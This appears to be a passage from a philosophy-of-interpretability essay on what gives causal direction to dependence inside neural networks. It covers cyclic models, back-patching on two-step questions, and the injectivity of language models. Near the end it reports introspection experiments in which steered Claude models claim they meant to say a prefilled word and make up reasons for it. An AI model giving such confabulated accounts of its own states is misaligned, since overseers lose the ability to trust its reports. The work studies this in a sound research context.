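$$u = x + \tfrac{1}{2}v \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{2}u$$

For $x = 3$, the only solution is $u = 4$ and $v = 2$. Setting $v$ to 6 raises $u$ to 6, and setting $u$ to 6 raises $v$ to 3. By the interventionist test, each variable causes the other, so neither comes first.

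Cyclic causal models can represent this. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to replace the equation for the edited variable, as in any structural causal model, and then solve all the equations again. The paper traces this method to earlier work that required the equations to have a single stable solution.

That requirement matters because an edit can leave a cyclic model with several solutions or none. An example in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) has the equation

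$$x_1 = x_1 + x_1^2 - x_2 + 1$$

which simplifies to $x_1^2 = x_2 - 1$. If someone sets $x_2$ to 5, then $x_1$ can be 2 or −2, and the model doesn't determine which. If they set $x_2$ to 0, no real number works. This can't happen in a model without cycles, where every edit leaves exactly one solution.

A network may fail to converge even when its equations have exactly one solution. The equations $u = 3 + 2v$ and $v = 2u$ have only the solution $u = -1$, $v = -2$. But a network that starts at zero and updates the two in turn gets $u = 3$, $v = 6$, $u = 15$, $v = 30$ and so on, without converging. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) distinguishes the existence of a solution from convergence to it, and an edit can affect both.

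### When unrolling removes the cycle

Suppose the first equilibrium network finds its solution by updating both activations in rounds. Each round uses the values from the one before:

$$u_k = 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}v_{k-1} \qquad v_k = \tfrac{1}{2}u_{k-1}$$

Starting from zero, $u$ takes the values 3, 3, 3.75, 3.75 and 3.94 as it approaches 4. If we unroll the loop by treating $u$ and $v$ in each round as separate variables, every arrow goes from one round to the next and the cycle disappears, as it did when we numbered the passes of DiffusionGemma.

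Unrolling also distinguishes two edits that the cyclic model can't distinguish. Once the network has settled, setting $v$ to 6 for one round raises $u$ to 6 in the next round, and $u$ then returns to 4. Holding $v$ at 6 in every round raises $u$ to 6 and keeps it there. Setting $v$ to 6 in the cyclic model corresponds to holding it. The one-round edit doesn't change where the network settles, but it can change the output if the network stops soon afterwards. As *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (2026) explains, a cyclic model gives the point where a system settles and leaves out how it gets there.

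Some cycles come only from the choice of variables. Geiger and colleagues show this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly going through it and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. For example, one pass sorts 3, 1, 2 by swapping 3 with 1 and then with 2. In a model with a variable for each place in the list after each pass, every pass depends only on the one before. Geiger and colleagues then merge all the values that a place takes into one variable. The first and second places now depend on each other, so the model has a cycle, even though the procedure never returns to an earlier step. Using separate variables for each pass again removes the cycle.

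Unrolling doesn't help as much when the network's equations don't specify how to solve them. A program could substitute the equilibrium network's second equation into the first, giving $u = 3 + u/4$, solve that for $u = 4$ and then compute $v = 2$. Another could find $v$ first. Both reach the same equilibrium as the program that works in rounds, and the equations don't include any of the three orders. Editing an intermediate value in one of these programs reveals how that program searches for the solution, but it doesn't make $u$ come before $v$ in the network, where each depends on the other.

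## What gives dependence a direction inside a network, and is it causal or mathematical?

Reversing every arrow in a dependence order gives another consistent order. In the small network from earlier, $h_2$ depends on $h_1$, which depends on the input. The numbers alone are also consistent with the reverse order, in which the input depends on $h_1$, which depends on $h_2$.

### Two programs with the same solutions

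This program computes the two activations from the input:

$$h_1 = 2x \qquad h_2 = h_1 + 3$$

A reversed program starts from $h_2$ and works back to $x$:

$$h_1 = h_2 - 3 \qquad x = h_1/2$$

The same values satisfy both, such as 1, 2 and 5 for $x$, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Someone who saw only the finished numbers couldn't tell which program had produced them. Editing $h_1$ tells them apart:

| Program | Starting value | $x$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
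|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, no edit | $x = 1$ | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Reversed, no edit | $h_2 = 5$ | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Forward, $h_1$ set to 6 | $x = 1$ | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Reversed, $h_1$ set to 6 | $h_2 = 5$ | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, makes the same point with a circuit that contains a multiplier and an adder. He adds that algebra can scramble the equations until none of them belongs to a particular variable. These two, for instance, also have the same solutions as the programs:

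$$h_1 + h_2 - 4x = 3 \qquad 3h_1 - h_2 - 4x = -3$$

To set $h_1$ to 6, we would have to delete the equation for $h_1$, but there isn't one. With $x$ at 1, deleting the left equation gives $h_2 = 17$ and deleting the right one gives $h_2 = 1$, while the forward program gives $h_2 = 9$.

Pearl traces causal direction to the choice of what to treat as outside the system. The forward program takes $x$ from outside, and the reversed program takes $h_2$. This choice may be fairly free for a scientist who studies part of the universe, but not for a running program, because someone has to supply one value and the machine computes the rest.

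### Networks as mathematical objects

Pearl's circuit is a physical device, so it seems natural to call its dependences causal. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, argues that a machine-learning system is an abstract object, so explanations of it are not strictly causal. His first reason is that textbooks present machine learning as fitting a mathematical function to data, and researchers who explain a system want to understand that function. His second is that the system is software, and he sides with philosophers who regard software as an abstract specification. The same network can run on many machines, and if a faulty chip computes 2 × 1 as 6, the chip has malfunctioned but the network hasn't changed. On his view, the electrical charges in the chip are causes and effects, but the network's activations strictly speaking are not.

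The two reasons concern different objects, a function and a specification of steps. A function only pairs inputs with outputs, so it has no hidden activations. The complete small network and a program that prints 7 compute the same function, since both output 7 for every input, but only the network has an $h_2$ to patch. A specification of the network's steps does include its activations. Researchers edit activations to find out which steps a network uses, so only the argument from software bears on their work.

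If activations are mathematical, it's hard to see how one could have been different. When $x$ is 1, $h_1$ is 2 × 1, which couldn't have been 6. Buijsman draws on a proposal by the philosophers Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, who evaluate claims about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. They consider impossible worlds in which that truth fails but as much as possible stays the same. Edits to activations don't seem to need impossible worlds, because setting $h_1$ to 6 replaces the line "$h_1 = 2x$" with "$h_1 = 6$", which gives a different program with ordinary arithmetic. The claim that $h_2$ depends on $h_1$ can then be a comparison between programs.

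### Dependence that runs both ways

Buijsman next removes the word "cause" from Woodward's conditions for an intervention and checks whether an edit can still meet them. An edit still changes the chosen variable and stops it depending on whatever normally determines it. Any change in the output still comes through the edited variable, because there is no other route. The researcher can still make sure the edit is unrelated to other parts of the system. So Buijsman thinks structural equations can describe a network even if none of its dependences is causal, as long as they run in one direction.

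Mathematical dependence doesn't obviously do that. Requiring $h_2$ to be 9 makes $x$ 3, as in the earlier backtracking example. This change meets all the stripped conditions with respect to $x$, since we chose the 9 ourselves and $x$ changed only because $h_2$ did. This is Hitchcock's problem with the tides again, and Woodward's reply to it relies on the causal facts that Buijsman has removed.

Baron and colleagues, like Jansson and Saatsi, look for the asymmetry in which facts determine which others. An input fixes the output, but many inputs may give the same output, so there is often no definite answer to what the input would have been if the output had been different. Marc Lange objects that the answer becomes definite once we fill in enough detail. If a mother shares 23 strawberries equally among 3 children, each gets 7 and 2 are left over. We can just as easily work out that she started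 with 23 from the 3 children, the 7 strawberries each and the 2 left over.

Buijsman adds that a class of software, known as algorithmic recourse, answers the backward question. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 50, and rejects an applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 10. Many changes would have led to approval, but the smallest, measured by straight-line distance, is to an income of 35 and savings of 15. With a suitable measure of distance, the backward question has a single answer.

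Buijsman's own solution is that the explanation is asymmetric because causation is asymmetric in the machines that run the software. In any implementation, the machine carries out earlier instructions before later ones, so values in the first line of code can't depend on values in the last. If someone changes the output during a run, the input stays the same.

As in the toy transformer, a machine can compute the activations in any order, as long as each one comes after those it depends on. The dependences determine which orders are possible, so execution order can't explain which activations depend on which.

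Execution still helps to explain the direction. A machine can use a value only after it has that value in memory, so $h_1$ has to come first when the machine carries out the program's instruction "$h_2 = h_1 + 3$". If nothing carried it out, the line would be an equation that we could solve for either variable. Buijsman's answer also gives no direction to $u$ and $v$ in an equilibrium network, because the network's equations don't specify any steps. That seems correct, since $u$ and $v$ depend on each other.

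Buijsman accepts that execution can't give a direction to every explanation of a machine-learning system. One of his examples is a theorem about three common standards of fairness between groups, which no classifier can meet all at once except in special cases. The theorem explains why a system that is perfectly fair by one standard isn't by the others, but it doesn't describe a procedure with earlier and later steps. Attention weights are a similar case in a transformer. They sum to one, so a high weight on one token goes with low weights on others, although the network doesn't compute any of these weights from another.

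### Computation as a kind of causal process

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take the opposite view, treating computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation. They adopt this starting point from earlier philosophers and acknowledge that others, such as Gualtiero Piccinini, deny it. They support it by pointing out that people debugging programs regularly talk about causes and effects among variables. Alan Turing's analysis of computation was persuasive partly because it described a mechanism, a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

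Geiger and colleagues treat a computational model as causal as long as it can be divided into variables and has a suitable notion of intervention. For a Turing machine, the variables can be the cells of the tape, and an intervention fixes a cell at a chosen symbol so that the machine cannot rewrite it. They exclude purely mathematical definitions of the computable functions, which describe what a program computes but not how it computes it.

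Like Buijsman, Geiger and colleagues describe computational models as abstract objects. They think any precise claim about a computation in a brain or another physical system has to start with a mathematical model of that system. Buijsman could accept all their equations and predict the same result for every edit. The disagreement is over whether a model that allows interventions is causal even when its variables aren't physical.

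If it is, a lot of arithmetic becomes causal. We can divide the strawberry problem into variables and define an intervention that sets the number per child to 6, which leaves 5 over. Few people would say that 7 being the quotient of 23 and 3 causes the remainder to be 2. But when a mother hands out the strawberries, giving each child one fewer does cause more to be left in the bowl. The equations are the same, so the difference has to come from what carries them out.

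A related debate is whether interpretability is a natural science like physics or a formal science like algebra. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, regard neural networks as mathematical objects but still call the field a natural science, because its researchers make observations and test conjectures instead of proving theorems. Unlike physicists, who look for mathematics to describe what they observe, interpretability researchers already have the complete mathematics of a network and use experiments to understand it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, and more reliant on evidence that people have to judge than on compact mathematical principles.

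Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define the field as one whose explanations must be "causal-mechanistic". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, likewise think the field seeks what philosophers of biology call mechanisms, which are organised parts whose causal interactions produce some behaviour. They would judge a division of a network into parts by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and they doubt that there is a single correct division.

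But studying a subject experimentally doesn't show that it is causal. As a teenager, Carl Friedrich Gauss counted the primes in tables of numbers and correctly guessed how quickly they thin out, about a century before anyone proved it. He worked from observations, but numbers don't cause anything. He also had no way to change whether 7 is prime and see what happened to the other primes. Interpretability researchers can change an activation and see what happens to later activations because a machine is running the network.

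### An edit is a write to memory

When $x$ is 1, the machine calculates $h_1 = 2$ and stores it as a pattern of electrical charges. A hook then replaces the 2 with 6. If the machine represents these as whole numbers in binary, 2 is 010 and 6 is 110, so the edit changes one bit. The next step reads the 6, adds 3 and stores 9. These physical events happen one after another, and storing the 6 causes the machine to store 9 in the same sense that pressing a switch causes a lamp to light. A stray particle that flipped the same bit would have the same effect.

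The hook also meets a requirement that Pearl's definition lacks. Woodward holds that an intervention on X must change X through a relationship distinct from the one between X and Y, and that no intervention is possible otherwise. The hook meets this requirement because the researcher's code sets $h_1$, and the network's own code then computes $h_2$ from it.

Identifying an activation can also require specifying a time. When two activations share a memory cell, the time of a write determines which one it edits. Suppose a program stores both $h_1$ and $h_2$ in one cell, $h$. It runs $h = 2x$ and then $h = h + 3$, so for an input of 1 the cell contains 2 and then 5. Writing 6 to the cell after the first line makes it end at 9. Holding it at 6 throughout, like a cell of Geiger and colleagues' Turing machine, makes it end at 6. The single write edits $h_1$, while holding the cell fixes both $h_1$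 and $h_2$.

Writing to memory directly establishes a causal claim about one machine during one run. The claim that $h_1$ affects $h_2$ in the network is more general, since it also applies to machines that store numbers differently and even to someone working with pencil and paper. We can connect the two claims by taking the general one to mean that, in every correct implementation, changing the physical state that stands for $h_1$ while leaving the rest of the procedure alone would change the later state that stands for $h_2$.

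On this view, as Buijsman holds, the specification contains no causes, but researchers' causal language is still justified because their experiments and predictions concern running machines. The view requires a way to identify the physical state that stands for $h_1$. This is easy for an activation, which has an address in memory, but much harder for a feature or an algorithm.

### Recovering the input from the activations

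Some neural networks really can run in either direction. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, mentions two designs that are invertible by construction, normalizing flows and reversible residual networks. A block of a reversible residual network takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and computes

$$c = a + F(b) \qquad d = b + G(c)$$

where $F$ and $G$ are ordinary pieces of neural network. Subtraction undoes each step:

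$$b = d - G(c) \qquad a = c - F(b)$$

Engineers can run such blocks backwards during training to recompute activations that they didn't have room to store. Suppose $F$ squares its input and $G$ doubles it. If $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, then $c = 5$ and $d = 12$, and the backward run recovers 1 and 2 from 5 and 12. In a forward run, changing $c$ from 5 to 6 raises $d$ to 14 and doesn't change $a$ or $b$. In a backward run, the same change to $c$ changes $b$ to 0 and $a$ to 6. The weights in $F$ and $G$ are the same in both runs, so they don't determine whether $b$ affects $c$ or $c$ affects $b$.

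Ordinary language models have no such backward program, but their activations can still identify the input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. The difference between two prompts' activations is a kind of smooth function of the weights that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly chosen weights have probability zero of landing in. For any two different prompts, they constructed weights that give different activations, so the function isn't zero everywhere. They also showed that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't move the weights into that set. When they compared about 5 billion pairs of real prompts, they found no pair with the same activations.

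The proof treats activations as exact real numbers. In tests by von Strauss, rounding activations to 8 bits produced no matches between different prompts, but rounding them to 4 bits produced a few. Some matches must exist even at ordinary precision, because there are more texts than states. Llama 3.1 8B represents the last token with 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each allow $2^{65{,}536}$ states, while its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows roughly $2^{67{,}900}$ texts of 4,000 tokens. Still, the chance of coming across two texts that share a state seems negligible.

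Nikolaou and colleagues then built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activations at a single layer. It tries different tokens in the first position, runs the network on each, and keeps the one whose activation matches, then repeats this for each later position. The algorithm recovered all 100 test prompts from a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, taking an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens.

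They conclude that this gives causal analyses of language models a sound foundation. The result does show that the activations retain all the information about the prompt, so if a probe fails to find it, that isn't because the network has discarded it. But, like a successful probe, the result doesn't show that the network uses that information. It also doesn't show that the activations influence the prompt. If a researcher overwrites the activations, the prompt stays the same, and the algorithm will find a different prompt or no match at all. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) distinguishes the two directions by calling the calculation from text to activations the forward map and the recovery of the text its inverse.

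The result also counts against the proposal by Baron and colleagues. If every set of activations comes from exactly one prompt, there is a definite answer to which prompt would have produced a different set, without choosing a measure of distance. By their standard, the dependence of activations on the prompt should then have no direction. But it still has one, because editing the prompt changes the activations and editing the activations doesn't change the prompt.

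They might reply that an asymmetry remains because most edited activations don't correspond to any prompt. The network can compute forward from these activations, but there is no prompt to recover by working backward. Reversible blocks lack even this asymmetry, because their backward equations work for any values of $c$ and $d$. Each run of a reversible block still has a clear causal direction, so the direction must come from something else.

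### Weights fitted to the inputs

Woodward's independence conditions might reveal the direction of dependence from unedited activations alone. One condition is that the way an effect responds to its cause should be unrelated to how common each value of the cause is. Woodward compares this to nature choosing the two by separate processes that aren't "tuned to" one another. In a neural network, however, training adjusts the weights until the network performs well on its training data, so the weights are tuned to which inputs were common. Buijsman mentions that people can often work out a system's training data, even without full access to it.

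Woodward states the condition in two ways, and a trained network satisfies only the counterfactual version, which requires the relation between cause and effect to still hold when the cause changes. The weights are fixed once training ends, so $h_2 = h_1 + 3$ and $h_1 = h_2 - 3$ both hold for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data. Changing the input therefore doesn't distinguish the two directions. Editing $h_1$ does, because in the forward program $h_2$ is still 3 higher than $h_1$, whereas $h_1$ is no longer twice $x$.

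The informational version requires that knowing how common the inputs are should reveal nothing specific about the relation, and the other way round. Woodward regards this as a possibly fallible stand-in for the counterfactual version. Training can make it fail in a way that reverses the apparent direction. Suppose 80% of the inputs to some neuron lie between 0 and 1, and 20% lie between 1 and 2, with each group spread evenly. Suppose also that training has made the neuron's activations spread evenly from 0 to 2. The neuron must then respond steeply where inputs are common and weakly where they are rare:

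| Input range | Share of inputs | Slope of response | Activation range | Share per unit of activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 80% | 1.6 | 0 to 1.6 | 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 20% | 0.4 | 1.6 to 2 | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 |

The slope matches how common each input value is, which violates the condition if the input is treated as the cause. The activation's values are all equally common, so their frequencies carry no information about the slope, and the condition holds if the activation is treated as the cause. A method based on this condition would therefore classify the activation as the cause of the input. How often real training produces such a close match is an empirical question, but the example shows why inferring causal direction from activations in this way would be risky.

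The other independence condition, that causes with no causal connection should be statistically independent, also fails within a single forward pass. The tokens of a prompt are the network's exogenous variables. The network doesn't compute "Eiffel" or "Tower" from the other, but the two usually occur together. Woodward recommends looking for a cause that the causal model has left out, and the people who write about the tower are an obvious one. Similarly, the weights match the inputs because both come from the same sort of text. Both conditions could therefore hold for the wider world even though they fail for a causal model that starts at the first layer.

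Researchers can restore independence by making random edits. Suppose a researcher randomly adds 1 to $h_1$ or subtracts 1 from it in each run, with no connection to the training data or the prompt. In the forward program, an input of 1 then gives an $h_2$ of 6 or 4, while $x$ remains 1. In the reversed program, a starting value of 5 gives an $x$ of 1.5 or 0.5, while $h_2$ remains 5. A steering vector made from the network's own activations depends on the weights, but its effect is still easy to measure because the researcher can run the same prompt without it.

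Trained networks therefore support Elliott and Lange's point that the link between independence and causal direction is contingent. Their example of p-ons and q-ons required an imaginary world with unfamiliar laws, which gave Woodward a reason to set it aside. A trained network is an ordinary system in which independence can fail while editing it still reveals the direction of influence. Woodward allows for such systems and accepts that any causal direction in them must have some other explanation. In a network, the explanation is that the machine has to read $h_1$ to produce $h_2$ but doesn't read $h_2$ to produce $h_1$.

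## What do experiments show when activations are patched against the order of computation?

Within one forward pass of an ordinary transformer, nothing in layer 20 can affect layer 10. But a researcher can save an activation from layer 20, run the same prompt again and write the saved value into layer 10. This technique, called back-patching, sometimes makes a language model correctly answer a question it had just got wrong. In other experiments, researchers go back to an early part of a conversation, edit the activations there, and change what the model later says about its own behaviour. Both kinds of experiment can look like influence running backwards.

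### Back-patching on two-step questions

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, introduced back-patching to study prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete this one, a model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono, without generating any text in between. They looked for questions where a model got each step right separately but failed on the combination. They also removed questions that the model could answer from a shortened prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is".

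To find where each step happens, they used a decoding method from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). The method copies an activation from one prompt into another that encourages the model to describe it. Here the second prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, then ends with a placeholder, "x". The copied activation replaces the one at "x", and if the model then describes John Lennon, they count the activation as encoding him.

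In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate answer (Lennon) first became decodable at about layer 8 on average, at the end of the first step ("Imagine"). When the model answered correctly, the final answer first became decodable at about layer 17, at the last word of the prompt. Each layer has its own weights, so if the model identifies Lennon only in layer 15, it can't use a fact about him stored only in layer 5. Biran and colleagues suspected that the model sometimes identifies Lennon too late to use the layers that store facts about him.

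Back-patching was their test. They recorded the residual stream at one position after some layer, reran the prompt, and wrote the recorded vector into the same position at a lower layer. The rest of the second run then proceeded as usual. They tried this separately at the end of the first step and at the end of the prompt. The table gives the share of wrong answers that they managed to correct:

| Model | Wrong answers tested | Patch at end of first step | Patch at end of prompt |
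|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% |

A question counted as corrected if at least one combination of source layer and target layer produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 combinations in which the target is below the source. Suppose each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by luck, independently of the others. The chance that at least one did so would be

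$$1 - 0.999^{496} \approx 0.39$$

which is close to several of the reported rates. Real combinations aren't independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so luck would produce fewer successes than this. The successes also follow a pattern. At the end of the prompt in LLaMA 2 13B, the patches that worked mostly went from upper layers to lower ones. Still, the percentages are an upper limit on what a well-chosen patch could achieve, and no fixed pair of layers achieved them.

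Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching kept 100% of the originally correct answers. They counted these the same way, so this means only that each answer stayed correct under at least one combination of layers, though others may have made it wrong. They acknowledge that back-patching isn't yet a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which layers to use.

### A control with another question's activation

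A patch might also help just by disturbing the computation. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) tests this by comparing each back-patch with a control that inserts an activation from a different prompt with a different answer. The paper samples 78 pairs of layers on 210 questions and retests the best two. The table gives the advantage over the control, in percentage points:

| Test | Layer 16 into 13 | Layer 19 into 10 |
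|---|---|---|
| First run, 210 questions used to choose the pairs | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| Second run, 420 questions | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| Third run, the original 210 questions | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| Third run, 420 new questions | 8.6 | −1.0 |

The better layer pair changed between the first run and the second, then changed back. The paper concludes that effects of this size don't reliably show where a model computes the second step. That seems right, but copying layer 16's activation into layer 13 beat the control every time, and in the third run the 95% confidence intervals for this pair excluded zero, so the activation's content probably contributes to the effect.

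The control's own score matters more. In the first two runs, the model answered between 29% and 36% of questions correctly when patched with an activation from an unrelated question. Those correct answers can't be due to the later layers' work on the question at hand. Biran and colleagues didn't subtract such successes, so their percentages don't show how much of the improvement came from the recorded content.

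### Moving an answer to an earlier place in the text

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a related patch to move a result to an earlier position in the text. One of their prompts is "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". A model processes "The current CEO of" before the words that identify the company. They replaced the activation at "of" with the activation from the end of the prompt, which should represent Microsoft. They also blocked attention between the two halves of the prompt, so the model had to rely on the patched activation to identify the CEO.

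With this patch, the model Vicuna 13B answered 50% of the questions correctly, compared with about 20% unaided and 36% when told to think step by step. The test had only 46 questions, and the comparison favors the patch. The patch counted as successful if any pair of layers worked, while the other methods had one attempt each. All the methods also had to produce the answer within 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning step by step.

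Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept and note that they used their knowledge of how the questions were built. The result suggests that a model can carry out the second step when it receives the first answer as an activation instead of a word.

### One causal graph for both runs

The three-token network from earlier shows what back-patching does. Layer 1 contains 1, 3 and 6, and layer 2 contains their running totals, 1, 4 and 10. To back-patch the last position, we record the 10 from layer 2, run the network again, and write 10 into layer 1 in place of 6. Layer 2 at that position is now 1 + 3 + 10 = 14.

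If the causal graph had one variable for each layer, it would contain a cycle, because layer 1 would affect layer 2 and layer 2 would affect layer 1. The equations for the last position would be

$$z^1 = z^2 \qquad z^2 = 4 + z^1$$

which have no solution. But the experiment has a definite result, 14. The graph needs separate variables for the two runs. Writing $a$ for the first run and $b$ for the second, the equations are

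$$a^1 = 6 \qquad a^2 = 4 + a^1 \qquad b^1 = a^2 \qquad b^2 = 4 + b^1$$

The arrows now form a chain, from $a^1$ to $a^2$ to $b^1$ to $b^2$. Further edits show which way influence runs:

| Edit | $a^1$ | $a^2$ | $b^1$ | $b^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second run without a patch | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Back-patch | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Back-patch, first run's layer 1 set to 7 | 7 | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| Second run's layer 1 set to 20 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 24 |

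Changes to the first run affect the second, but not the reverse. The first run has already finished when the researcher edits the second, so the patch involves no backward causation of the kind that some physical theories seem to allow. The source layer is "later" only in the dependence order of its own run.

The graph also shows that back-patching lengthens the computation. Suppose a researcher copies the vector after layer 20 of a 32-layer model and writes it in after layer 10. Layers 11 to 20 then process the vector twice, so the longest chain at that position grows from 32 layers to 42. A looped transformer gains depth in a similar way, but its designers built the loop in and trained the weights to use it, whereas back-patching adds the loop after training and only for one position's vector.

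If the patched run gives the right answer and an unpatched run doesn't, then the layers above the patch can use the vector they received. If that vector also works better than one from another question, the layers are using something specific to the question. This doesn't show that they normally receive such vectors. In ordinary use, layer 20 can affect layer 11 only at later positions, and only by changing which token the model outputs. Back-patching can't reveal a hidden feedback route, because the researcher supplies the route. The patched layer also receives a vector unlike its usual inputs, which is a problem for many edits to activations.

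### Three explanations of the improvement

Back-patching might still show why the first run failed. Biran and colleagues attribute the failure to the model identifying the intermediate answer too late. If so, that answer should become decodable at a higher layer when the model fails than when it succeeds. This was true on average in four of their six models. In LLaMA 3 8B, for example, the answer became decodable at layer 11.9 on average for failures and 8.9 for successes. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the average layer was slightly lower for failures.

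Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, only partly agree. They used a different form of prompt, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the right answer is Leopold. On 568 questions about people, Llama 2 7B gave the right answer 52% of the time and the intermediate answer, such as Mozart's mother Maria, 42% of the time. The upper layers at the word "mother" already represent Maria. In the failures, information from those layers reaches the last position at about layer 28, when only a few layers remain to work out whom Maria married. The remaining layers do raise the score for Leopold, but the incoming information raises the score for Maria more. If this explanation is right, the upper layers do carry out the second step, which Biran and colleagues suggested was missing there.

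Yu and colleagues then built a trainable version of back-patching called back attention. After an ordinary pass, a lower layer computes queries and the higher layers supply the keys and values, so the lower layer can use their results at any position it can attend to. The model adds the attention output to the lower layer's input and recomputes the pass. On the Mozart prompt, the trained mechanism mostly copied from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" into layer 6 at the last position.

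Back attention raised accuracy on two-step questions from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B, with similar gains in three other models. But Yu and colleagues trained the added weights and compared the result with the original models, so some of the gain may come from the training. Their addition experiment is a cleaner test because they trained every network from scratch. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer transformer reached 92.5%, and a one-layer transformer with back attention reached 93.8%. Running one layer twice, with a suitable connection between the runs, did about as well as using two layers.

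Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether models take the steps in order. They used the same decoding method on questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became decodable from the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate answer became decodable from the subject of the question only at layer 5.6. Among questions where they could decode both, the final answer became decodable first in 37% of two-step questions, 46% of three-step questions and 70% of four-step questions. On two-step questions, the kind that Biran and colleagues studied, the intermediate answer still became decodable before the final answer on average.

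Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers recall many facts that the text makes likely, including possible final answers, and that attention in the upper layers selects among them. A model might therefore form a rough estimate of the final answer before it computes the intermediate ones. They interpret back-patching as making up for weak recall in the lower layers, because inserting a vector from a higher layer would make the right final answer more likely to be among the facts recalled.

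Their evidence has two weaknesses. First, an answer that becomes decodable at layer 4 may not have been computed by layer 4, because the decoding prompt runs the activation through more layers, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge can add information. Second, the early guess may not matter much in a stronger model. When Liu and colleagues corrupted activations to see which ones mattered, the lower layers at the last few tokens had a larger effect than the subject in GPT-J, an older and weaker model, but a much smaller effect than the subject in Llama 3 8B.

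All three explanations predict that back-patching will help, so its success doesn't show which is right. The patch also changes both the content of the lower layer and the number of layers that remain. Other measurements on the second run would be more informative. If the first explanation is right, ablating the MLPs that store the second fact in the repeated layers should undo the correction. If Yu and colleagues are right, successful patches should mainly replace intermediate answers with final ones, and much less often correct other kinds of mistakes.

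### Injecting a concept before a word

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) reports experiments on Anthropic's Claude models that edit activations from an earlier part of a conversation. The model reads a sentence and has to say what word comes to mind, but the researcher fills in its reply with a random word such as "bread". The researcher then asks whether the model meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models typically answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

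The researcher then repeats the conversation, but adds a vector for "bread" to the model's activations while it processes the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 now often says that it meant to say "bread", and makes up a reason why the word came to mind. Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and found that the injection reduced how often the model called the word an accident. The effect was largest at a layer slightly over halfway up the network.

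Two controls narrow down the explanation. When Lindsey injected a random other word into the same sentence, the model was less likely to accept "bread", so the effect depends on a match between the injected concept and the word in the reply. When he injected "bread" after the reply, during the question about it, the model was no more likely to accept the word. Both placements come before the model's answer, so if the injection only biased the model toward anything related to bread, the later placement should have made acceptance more likely too.

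Lindsey describes the injection as retroactive, but there are again two runs. In the first, the model's answer is that the word was an accident, and that answer never changes. In the second, the injection comes earlier in the text than both the reply and the question. Influence runs from the sentence to the model's answer, upwards through the layers and forwards through the text.

In an ordinary conversation, the model's activations at the end of the prompt determine the word it says. Here the researcher fixed the word, so it would have been "bread" with or without the injection. By the interventionist test, the injected concept is therefore a cause of the model's claim that it meant to say "bread", but not of the word itself. The model may have been in a state that would have led it to say "bread", much as a person may be about to say a word when someone else says it first. Its answer seems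 to depend on whether the word fits that earlier state, not on what produced the word.

Lindsey suggests that some attention heads compare the word in the reply with the model's earlier prediction, which they can read from stored activations. Alternatively, the model may reread the sentence and recompute its prediction. An injection might then make the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looks like a sensible reply. To guard against this, Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy the sentence exactly. This would detect misread words, but a model might copy the sentence perfectly and still associate it with bread. The controls make it likely that the model relies on activations from before the reply, but they don't establish whether it uses a stored prediction or an altered representation of the sentence.

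### Detecting an injection after it has stopped

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model can directly report an earlier injection. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in layers 21 to 42 while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the steering vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The text of the first part was the same with and without the injection, so information about the injection could reach the model's answer only through the KV cache.

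They measured the probability of "yes" as the next word, averaged over nine concepts:

| Prompt | No injection | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| With an explanation | 0.8% | 39.9% |

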